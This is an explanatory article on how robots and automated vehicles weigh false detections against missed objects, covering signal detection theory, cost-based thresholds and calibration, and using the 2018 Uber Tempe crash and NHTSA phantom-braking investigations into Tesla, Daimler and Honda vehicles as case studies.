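# False detections and missed objects in robots, vehicles and other embodied AI: how to weigh the two errors

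## The two errors and how a threshold trades one for the other

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world or a simulation of it, such as a robot or an automated vehicle. Its sensors often leave some doubt about what is in front of it, so it can make two kinds of error. It can report or act on an object that is not there, called a hallucinated object or, in older work on detection, a false alarm. It can also fail to report or act on an object that is there and matters to the task, called a missed object. Designers can almost always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and the two seldom have equally serious consequences, so somebody has to choose the balance. Often the balance is set by one number in the software, called the threshold or criterion, which is the strength of evidence above which the system acts.

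A delivery robot is driving down a badly lit warehouse aisle when its camera picks up a low, dark shape a few metres ahead that could be a kneeling person or a shadow. The robot can stop or drive on, and the shape either is a person or isn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | Hit | False alarm: a pointless stop |
| Robot drives on | Miss: a likely collision | Correct silence |

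The same table applies to automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a vehicle by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. A false alarm is a hard stop on a clear road, and a miss is a crash that braking could have prevented or made less severe.

Engineers summarise many such cases with a few rates, which are easy to confuse because they divide by different totals. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of objects present that the system detects. The false alarm rate is the share of object-free cases in which it reports an object. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of its alarms that are true. The base rate is how often the object is present at all. If an object is present in one case out of a thousand, a detector with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent has a precision of only 9 percent.

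### Evidence, sensitivity and the threshold

The standard account of this trade-off is signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work and statistical decision theory. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a changing voltage for a set time and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. David Green and John Swets applied the theory to human perception in a 1966 book, and Swets later applied it to medicine and other fields. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) treats turning graded evidence into a yes-or-no decision as a problem in its own right.

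Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the usual model, which reduces all the evidence at a given moment to one number, x. This number tends to be larger when the object is there, but it varies even if the scene stays the same, because lighting, fog and sensor noise vary. The model treats x as normally distributed with the same spread σ in both situations, with mean μ_N for empty scenes and μ_S for scenes with an object. The two bell curves overlap, and a value of x in the overlap could have come from either.

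How badly they overlap depends on the distance between the means, in units of the spread. This is the sensitivity, d' (read "d-prime"):

$$d' = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_N}{\sigma}$$

Nothing changes if the scale puts the empty-scene curve at 0 with a spread of 1, so that the object curve sits at d'. Let the robot stop whenever x exceeds a threshold c, and write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

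$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(c).$$

Both rates contain the same c. Lower it and both rise; raise it and both fall. No setting of c improves the two together.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade with a hypothetical but realistic case from mammography. A radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5 percent catches 80 of every 100 cancers and raises false alarms for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If the radiologist lowers the threshold to 2 percent, those numbers rise to 95 and 50. The two settings imply almost the same d', about 1.7 and 1.6, so the radiologist distinguishes women with cancer from women without it about equally well at both. The lower threshold catches 15 more of every 100 cancers but raises 30 more false alarms per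 100 women without cancer. Because far more women are without cancer than with it, the additional false alarms outnumber the additional cancers found by much more than two to one.

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). It starts at the lower left, where the system never raises an alarm, and climbs to the upper right, where it always does. A larger d' bends the curve towards the upper left corner.

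People behave roughly as this picture predicts. In *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, Galanter (1978) describes experiments in which listeners reported whether they had heard a weak sound. The experimenters kept the sound the same but changed what they paid for right and wrong answers. When the reward for hits was generous and the fine for false alarms was small, listeners answered yes more often, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rose. The results for the different payment schemes lay along a single curve because the payments changed the listeners' threshold for answering yes, not how well they could hear the sound.

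Reducing both errors requires a higher curve, which takes better evidence from a cleaner sensor, a second sensor, or a model that extracts more information from the same data. Swets and colleagues describe a study, by a team that included Swets, of general radiologists reading mammograms. Reading as they usually did, the radiologists could catch 67 percent of cancers at a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Months later they read the same cases with a checklist of visual features and a computed probability of cancer for each case. With these aids they could catch 80 percent of cancers at the same false alarm rate, or still catch 67 percent with a false alarm rate of 8 percent, so someone still had to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

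### The rule that minimises cost

Where on its curve should a detector sit? Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_miss, and correct outcomes cost nothing. Let p be the probability, given everything the sensors show, that a person is in the aisle. If the robot stops, it pays C_FA in the cases where nobody is there, so stopping costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average. Driving on costs p × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_miss, and solving for p gives

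$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The best threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is R times as bad, the robot should stop when the probability that an object is present reaches 1/(1 + R). That threshold is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad, 10 percent when a miss is nine times as bad, and about 0.1 percent when a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

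Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use the same rule to decide which of a driving camera's detections to keep. They describe the cost ratio as the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. This description is helpful because most people find it easier to choose that number than to put a price on a collision.

The probability p already has the base rate inside it. Bayes' rule separates the two. Call the base rate b, and call L(x) the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence x is with an object present than without one. The odds that an object is there, p/(1 − p), equal L(x) × b/(1 − b). Putting that into the rule gives the equivalent form

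$$L(x) > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The likelihood ratio at the threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at the corresponding point, so the right-hand side determines the operating point on the curve. It grows as objects become rarer, which makes the threshold stricter, and shrinks as misses become more harmful, which makes the threshold more lenient. The two effects multiply, and in safety work they usually oppose each other. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where bombs are almost never present but missing one is a catastrophe, and adds that people set thresholds poorly when the odds are so far from even.

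Setting the threshold requires the base rate as well as the stakes, so the danger of a miss does not by itself justify a low threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to make this point in a debate among philosophers of science about how far moral costs should raise or lower the standard of evidence for a claim.

HIV blood tests show how much the best threshold depends on how common the infection is. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Even if the harm from each error is the same in both groups, the best likelihood-ratio threshold falls from around 3,000 for the donors to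 nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

The assumption that correct outcomes are free is a convenience. A robot that rightly stops for a person still loses time, and a car that rightly brakes may still hit something, only more slowly. The general rule, which Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson and colleagues, gives each of the four outcomes its own value V:

$$L(x) > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct silence}} - V_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} - V_{\text{miss}}}$$

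*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on automated detection of the heart-rhythm disorder atrial fibrillation, derives the matching threshold on probability, with costs in place of values:

$$p \geq \frac{C_{\text{FA}} - C_{\text{correct silence}}}{(C_{\text{FA}} - C_{\text{correct silence}}) + (C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{hit}})}$$

In both versions, the threshold depends on how much difference acting makes. If a car is so close to an obstacle that braking barely helps, a correct detection ends nearly as badly as a miss, the last bracket shrinks towards zero, and the threshold rises towards 1. So even when a miss would be terrible, there may be little reason to brake on weak evidence. In the heart-rhythm work, the best threshold was 0.381 for an assumed stroke probability of 2.5 percent, 0.293 for 3.7 percent and 0.218 for 5.5 percent. All three are well below 0.5, the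 threshold that treats the two errors as equally bad.

### A worked example: a rare object and a costly miss

In the warehouse example, suppose a person is in the robot's way in one case out of a thousand, a base rate of 0.001, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 pointless stops. The robot has good sensors (d' = 3), and we assume the equal-spread bell curves from above, with the noise mean at 0.

The likelihood ratio must exceed (0.999/0.001) × (1/1,000), which is 0.999. Rarity multiplies the requirement by 999 and the cost ratio divides it by 1,000, so they all but cancel. For the bell-curve model Landy derives the threshold on the evidence scale that corresponds to a required likelihood ratio β:

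$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

With d' = 3 and β = 0.999, the second term is about −0.0003, so c is 1.50, midway between the two curves. The hit rate is Φ(1.5), or 93.3 percent, and the false alarm rate is 6.7 percent.

Even at these rates, most of the robot's stops are false alarms, because people are rarely in the way. In a million cases, there are 1,000 people in the way, and the robot stops for 933 of them. It also stops in about 66,800 of the 999,000 cases with nobody there, so only 1.4 percent of its stops are for a real person. The detector that minimises cost therefore raises about 70 false alarms for each real person.

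This is the right answer to the problem as posed, not a sign that the detector is broken. The 67 misses are about as bad as 67,000 pointless stops. Adding the 66,800 actual pointless stops gives a total of roughly 134,000, compared with 1,000,000 for a robot that never stopped. No other threshold gives a lower total with these sensors and this weighting of the two errors.

Accuracy, the share of all cases the system gets right, hides nearly all of this. The table compares three policies over the same million cases, expressing the harm from each policy's errors as an equivalent number of pointless stops.

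| Policy | People missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% | none | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold 3.80, the most accurate | 789 | 72 | 99.91% | 75% | 789,000 |
| Threshold 1.50, the cheapest | 67 | 66,800 | 93.3% | 1.4% | 134,000 |

A robot that ignores its camera altogether is 99.9 percent accurate. The most accurate threshold is the one that treats the two errors as equally bad, and with it the robot drives into almost four out of five people. The policy that does the least total harm is by far the least accurate of the three. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and when objects are rare, almost all of it comes from cases where the robot correctly reports nothing.

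The F-score, which engineers often prefer for rare objects, ignores cases where the detector correctly reports nothing, but it too implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. Its common version, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Taylor and colleagues calculated that tuning their driving detector for F1 amounts to a cost ratio of about 1.8, while tuning it for F2, which gives recall more weight, amounts to about 6.2. A team that tunes a vehicle's detector for the best F1 is in effect treating a missed pedestrian as not quite twice as bad as a false alarm, probably without meaning to.

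Precision is often low, even at a sensible threshold, when the thing to detect is rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that because collisions are so rare, even an alarm with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming. Adding a confirmatory test does not always solve the problem. Swets and colleagues report that among company employees with an HIV base rate of about 0.003, a person who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had only a 13 percent probability of infection.

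Better sensors raise precision, but slowly. With the same base rate and cost ratio, and the threshold reset to its optimum each time, precision rises from 1.4 percent to 4 percent at a d' of 4, 14 percent at 5, and 43 percent at 6. At a d' of 6, the robot misses about one person in 740, and most of its stops are still false alarms.

The example makes three simplifications. It treats every case as separate, but a camera that delivers thirty frames a second gives the robot thirty chances to be wrong about one shadow, and the robot stops for that shadow only once. The "70" therefore depends on what counts as a case. The example also gives each false alarm the same weight, however many came before it, although people respond less to alarms that are mostly false. Finally, it allows only two actions. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with a graded set of actions can set several thresholds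 at once. A robot could slow down on weak evidence, which does little harm, and save the full stop for stronger evidence.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a true probability, but the confidence score a detector gives each object it reports may not be one. The score can be used as p only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the reported objects are actually there. For example, of the objects reported at 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be there.

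A detector's scores can be well calibrated for some objects and not for others. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) considers the case where a score of, say, 0.4 indicates a different probability of a true detection for a nearby object than for a distant one. The paper proves that the cost-minimising threshold is the lowest score at which the odds of a true detection reach C_FA/C_miss. If the odds at a given score vary with distance, the threshold must vary too. A single threshold for the whole image then implicitly applies different cost ratios to near and distant objects.

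Weather has a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues fitted a model that turns the raw output of YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector, into probabilities. These probabilities closely matched the share of detections that were real on ordinary driving images, but not in fog. If a missed object counts as ten times as bad as a false detection, the rule keeps any detection with a probability of at least 9.1 percent. In fog, 17 percent of the detections that the model put near that figure were real. The system would therefore have discarded some detections just below the threshold that were worth keeping at that ratio.

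Recalibration can fix that kind of error but cannot restore evidence lost to darkness. In the same study, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Choosing a separate threshold for each night-time condition let the researchers reduce misses to 20 percent, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In a separate set of real traffic images from fog, rain, snow and sand, meeting the same 20 percent target produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. When a designer fixes the miss rate and lets false alarms vary, the limit on misses looks equally strict everywhere, but the implied cost ratio varies widely between conditions. No threshold could recover the 11 to 18 percent of objects that received no usable score from the detector. The researchers propose setting the cost ratio directly, which seems better, but they have not yet fully tested it.

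The ratio has to come from outside the mathematics. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) studies robots that act on their own prediction when their uncertainty is low and otherwise hand over to a fallback. As the penalty for a wrong action rose from half to twenty times the penalty for handing over, the best limit on uncertainty fell from 1.0, at which the robot acts on every prediction, to 0.236, at which it hands over much of the time. The method calculates the threshold from these penalties, but whoever deploys the robot has to estimate them.

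People who are not given a threshold choose their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 200 technicians inspect them for cracks of the kind that form in aircraft wings. Swets and colleagues plotted the results and found that skill differed a good deal from base to base, but thresholds varied across almost the whole possible range. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, and others called nearly every sound piece of metal cracked.

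## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash: braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators the system's data, so they could reconstruct what the system had detected, predicted and planned at each moment.

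### From first detection to impact

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system recorded no sensor faults on the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
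| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the way; plan to steer around it |
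| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the way; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last second and a half for a right turn on its route, not in response to Herzberg.

The system used the labels to predict where objects would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. It refined these predictions with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, but discarded that history whenever the label changed. As a result, it repeatedly lost the positions that showed Herzberg walking steadily across the road.

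The system never classified her as a pedestrian. That label might have helped, because the system could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed if it kept the label long enough. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for anyone away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

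In signal detection terms, discarding the history lowered the system's sensitivity. Several seconds of positions would have distinguished a person crossing the road from a stationary object far better than one position could. That failure used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds. By the time 1.2 seconds remained, the system had correctly detected that something was in the car's path and a collision was imminent. Its response then depended on a rule about when to brake.

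### How action suppression worked

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so it measures how abruptly the car brakes. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this step "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it had added it out of concern that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

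The NTSB found that no alert sounded when the system began suppressing braking. The first alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. Some press accounts instead say the car warned its operator when suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as suppressing braking "while simultaneously alerting" the driver. An earlier alert might not have saved Herzberg, since the operator looked up on her own about a second before impact and still touched the wheel only at the last instant. In an emergency with a little more time, it could have changed the outcome.

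If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to make the crash less severe.

These two rules worked badly together because any emergency that triggered suppression was already beyond the system's limits, and a second's delay normally put it further beyond them. Full braking could follow only if something changed during that second, such as the person moving clear or the system revising its prediction. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began, and stopping in that distance would have taken a steady deceleration of roughly 8.4 m/s². That was over Uber's limit but within the car's ability, since Tempe police had put its average braking on that road at 0.92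 g, or about 9 m/s². One second later, the car was less than 4 metres away and stopping would have taken more than 45 m/s², which no road car can manage.

Under the rule given earlier, the threshold depends on how much better it is to detect a hazard than to miss it. Uber's software in effect set that difference at zero whenever a collision was unavoidable, as though being hit at 17 mph were no better than being hit at 39. During the one-second suppression period, no amount of evidence could trigger hard braking. The suppression applied only to hazards that needed hard braking, which are the most urgent ones.

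### What immediate braking could have done

A rough calculation shows how much the suppressed second cost. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, with 22.3 metres to go. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that instant, its speed v on reaching Herzberg's position would have been given by

$$v^2 = 19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3,$$

which makes v about 7.8 metres per second, or between 17 and 18 mph. The energy of the impact would have been about a fifth of what it was.

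But even without suppression, the system's jerk limit would have prevented it from braking like that. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. The table shows the result under several assumptions. All the figures except the recorded one are idealised estimates based on the speeds in the data. They leave out any delay in the brakes and assume Herzberg would have been in the same place.

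| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None, as recorded | 39 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 0.71 g, with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later | about 23 mph |
| 0.71 g at once | 17 to 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | stops about 1.5 metres short |

The figure in the second row is calculated from no initial braking. Including the gentle slowdown already under way for the turn lowers it to about 30 mph. In the last row, a brake delay of a tenth of a second would use up the whole margin.

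The crash would probably still have been severe if Uber had removed only the one-second hold. The hold, the jerk limit and the decision not to brake just to soften an impact were all meant to avoid needless hard braking, and all three were needed to make the emergency response as weak as it was.

The estimates in the NTSB report concern other systems. Volvo simulated its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are much better than the estimates above, partly because Volvo's system would have acted 0.2 seconds sooner and partly because the simulation let Herzberg keep walking. In all 17 cases, slowing the car gave her time to get past. Even the 0.71 g stop in the table would have delayed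 the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough for her to walk perhaps half a metre, so the estimates above may be too pessimistic on that point. Volvo also assumed ideal sensors, which makes its results look better. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general result, because the same car model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

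Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the software had changed in other ways besides braking and path prediction, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Still, most of the gain must have come from better perception and prediction, because they gave the car enough extra time that it hardly needed emergency braking.

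### The case for relying on a human

There was a serious argument for holding back the brakes. An experimental system makes many mistakes, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, for example by being hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. Drivers of production cars later complained to US regulators about braking for no visible reason.

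In 2018, Business Insider quoted an internal email in which several Uber engineers explained their decision. They wrote that emergency actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, "so it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions". The operator would deal with real emergencies. Templeton, a commentator on automated driving, argued similarly in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018) that with good safety drivers, limiting a prototype's hard braking "is not on its own a crazy thing to do", and that these drivers would usually brake earlier and more gently than the software.

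The cost rule shows what such a backup is worth. Suppose that when the system fails to brake for a real object, the operator also fails to act in a fraction q of cases. A miss by the system then costs only q × C_miss on average, and the system should brake when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + q \times C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the threshold with nobody at the wheel is 0.1 percent, as before. With an operator who catches 99 of every 100 misses, a miss is effectively only 10 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to about 9 percent, which would prevent a great many false alarms. With an operator who catches only two in three, the threshold is 0.3 percent. The argument for tolerating misses therefore depends entirely on q, which has to be measured.

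In their email, the engineers were inconsistent about how far they could rely on the operator. They considered false braking dangerous because the operator might not take over in time, but they left real emergencies to the same operator. If operators are slow to react, both false braking and missed pedestrians become more dangerous, and missing a pedestrian is likely to do far more harm.

The email also may not include the whole motive. According to Business Insider, two days before it went out, a product team had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration, and managers were preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive. Some employees believed that the wish for a smooth ride had taken priority over safety. The NTSB records only Uber's stated concern about false alarms. If the employees were right, Uber also wanted to avoid false alarms because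 they would be embarrassing in front of the chief executive, and that motive would raise the braking threshold without making anyone safer.

### Why the backup failed

On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in about the last three minutes. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

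An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. So the plan could have worked, but Uber had done little to make sure operators followed it. In autumn 2017 it had gone from two operators per car to one, who now also had to log events on a tablet. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use, which was evidence that q was not close to zero. But Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so it could not work out how common the problem was or estimate q.

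The value of q also changes as the system improves. The NTSB attributed the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works, and cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. As failures become rarer, the operator is needed less often but is more likely to be looking away when one occurs.

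The car also lacked a second backup. Uber had disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber's system was in some respects less capable than the production system it replaced.

Templeton suggested two less risky ways to limit false braking. The car could require stronger evidence before braking when another vehicle was close behind, and brake more readily when the road behind was clear, because false braking is more dangerous when someone could hit the car from behind. It could also sound an alert when an obstacle was probable but uncertain, and brake hard only on stronger evidence.

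### The findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators too weakly and lacking measures against complacency, and it traced all three problems to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

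Its judgement on the braking rules was more measured than much of the press coverage. Briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", it wrote, because an experimental system will raise false alarms. Its formal finding was that the rule against emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. That emphasis seems right, because a brief delay to check a doubtful detection at least provides some information, whereas refusing to brake once a collision is certain has almost no benefit.

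Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 after changing most of this. It had gradually shortened and then removed the suppression period, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

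Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed suppression, but this does not show that the old software could have done without suppression at the old speeds. The new tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the old ones had run at up to 45 mph. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph, so far fewer situations call for hard braking. The perception software had also changed, which could by itself have kept false alarms down.

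## Investigations of braking for objects that were not there: Tesla cars and Freightliner trucks

Uber's engineers held back emergency braking because they feared that a car braking hard for nothing would cause crashes. Complaints about production vehicles give some idea of how often false braking happens and how much harm it does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, has investigated several manufacturers over the problem, which drivers often call "phantom braking". Its investigations of Tesla cars and Daimler trucks are useful to compare because Daimler had two dozen crashes despite few reports, while Tesla had far more reports and no known crashes.

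NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and upgrades the case to an engineering analysis if the problem looks serious enough. According to Carrier Management (2024), the agency must take this second step before it can demand a recall.

### Tesla: many reports and no known crashes

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22002, into about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. The closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical event in which a car on cruise control at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely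 or leave their lanes.

That description covers a wide range of braking. Slowing by 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 0.15 g, which is mild. Slowing by 20 mph in one second is about 0.9 g, close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road.

The investigation covered Tesla's cruise control and its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving functions, which control the car's speed while the driver supervises. It did not cover Tesla's automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road whether or not those systems are on and gives audible and visible warnings when it brakes.

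After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 reports, or 3.7 for every 100 cars. Nearly all came from Tesla's own records, and drivers sent only 1,182 complaints to the agency. The share of cars affected may be lower than 3.7 percent, because some cars may have had more than one report. The same table lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, without explaining what that count covers. If it covers all the reports, about 0.5 percent of the cars were involved, averaging roughly seven reports each. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries.

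### Daimler: few reports, but 24 with a crash

NHTSA opened its truck investigation, PE23010, in May 2023, when it had 18 complaints and no reported crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25006, in October 2025. By then, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), it had reports on 347 different trucks, out of an estimated 250,000 Freightliner Cascadias and Western Star 5700s from model years 2017 to 2022. Of these reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The document is inconsistent about the death, since its table lists one fatal incident but zero fatalities, and it does not establish that false braking was the cause.

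The trucks' emergency braking systems applied the brakes. According to complaints quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Evaluate AEB System Errors on Certain Cascadias*, some trucks braked briefly and lost little speed, while others came to "a complete stop in the travel lane". Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

Some of the triggers were real objects that posed no danger. Drivers quoted by Trucking Dive described false braking as they approached bridges and overhead signs. In an NHTSA test, a Cascadia braked hard for a steel plate covering a trench. The false-activation tests in the US automatic braking rule also include a steel trench plate. Daimler objected that NHTSA's test did not represent real driving, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Investigating Daimler’s Freightliner Cascadia Trucks Over False Positive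 AEB Braking*. Daimler Truck North America sent a letter advising drivers to avoid one overpass in Kentucky. It said that those who had to cross should be ready to override the brakes and would probably have the least trouble in the far-right lane.

False alarms at the overpass are probably not independent, since a truck that brakes there once is likely to do so again, as are other trucks with the same system. Raising the threshold everywhere would be a clumsy remedy, because it would also delay braking for real obstacles on roads where the system works well. Better evidence about overpasses, or a rule for known locations, would reduce false braking with fewer missed objects.

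NHTSA also found that three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, but that trucks of the same models and years with another braking system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. So the number of false alarms depends partly on the braking system. But the claims cannot show whether OnGuard distinguished obstacles better or required stronger evidence before braking, in which case it might miss more of them.

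The investigation has moved slowly since the upgrade. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), sent on 27 April, NHTSA asked Daimler for its false positive rate, its ROC curve and the thresholds for each stage of warning and braking. These figures could settle the question about OnGuard if the agency obtains them for both systems. In May, the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) gave the company until 13 July to answer the technical questions. NHTSA has published no recall or closing report since then, so the case appears to still be open.

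### Honda and Nissan: emergency braking in cars

The Tesla and Daimler cases differ in both vehicle type and braking type. Investigations of Honda and Nissan help to separate these two differences because they concern emergency braking in ordinary cars.

The largest investigation covers about 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA24002, in April 2024. By then the agency had 2,876 reports, 47 involving a crash and 93 an injury. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. But NHTSA noted that many complainants said their dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

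In July 2026 Honda offered new software for some of these cars, the 2018–20 Accord and most 2017–19 CR-Vs, in what it called a product update, not a recall. The first version of American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) said that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, American Honda replaced that wording with a promise to "enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows down or how much. Changing when the car brakes can mean a stricter threshold, while reducing how hard it brakes makes each false alarm less harmful. Either change could also weaken the response to a real obstacle, and the bulletin gives no test results.

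A smaller investigation, EA25002, covers the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash, among an estimated 295,125 cars. Both Honda investigations appear to still be open.

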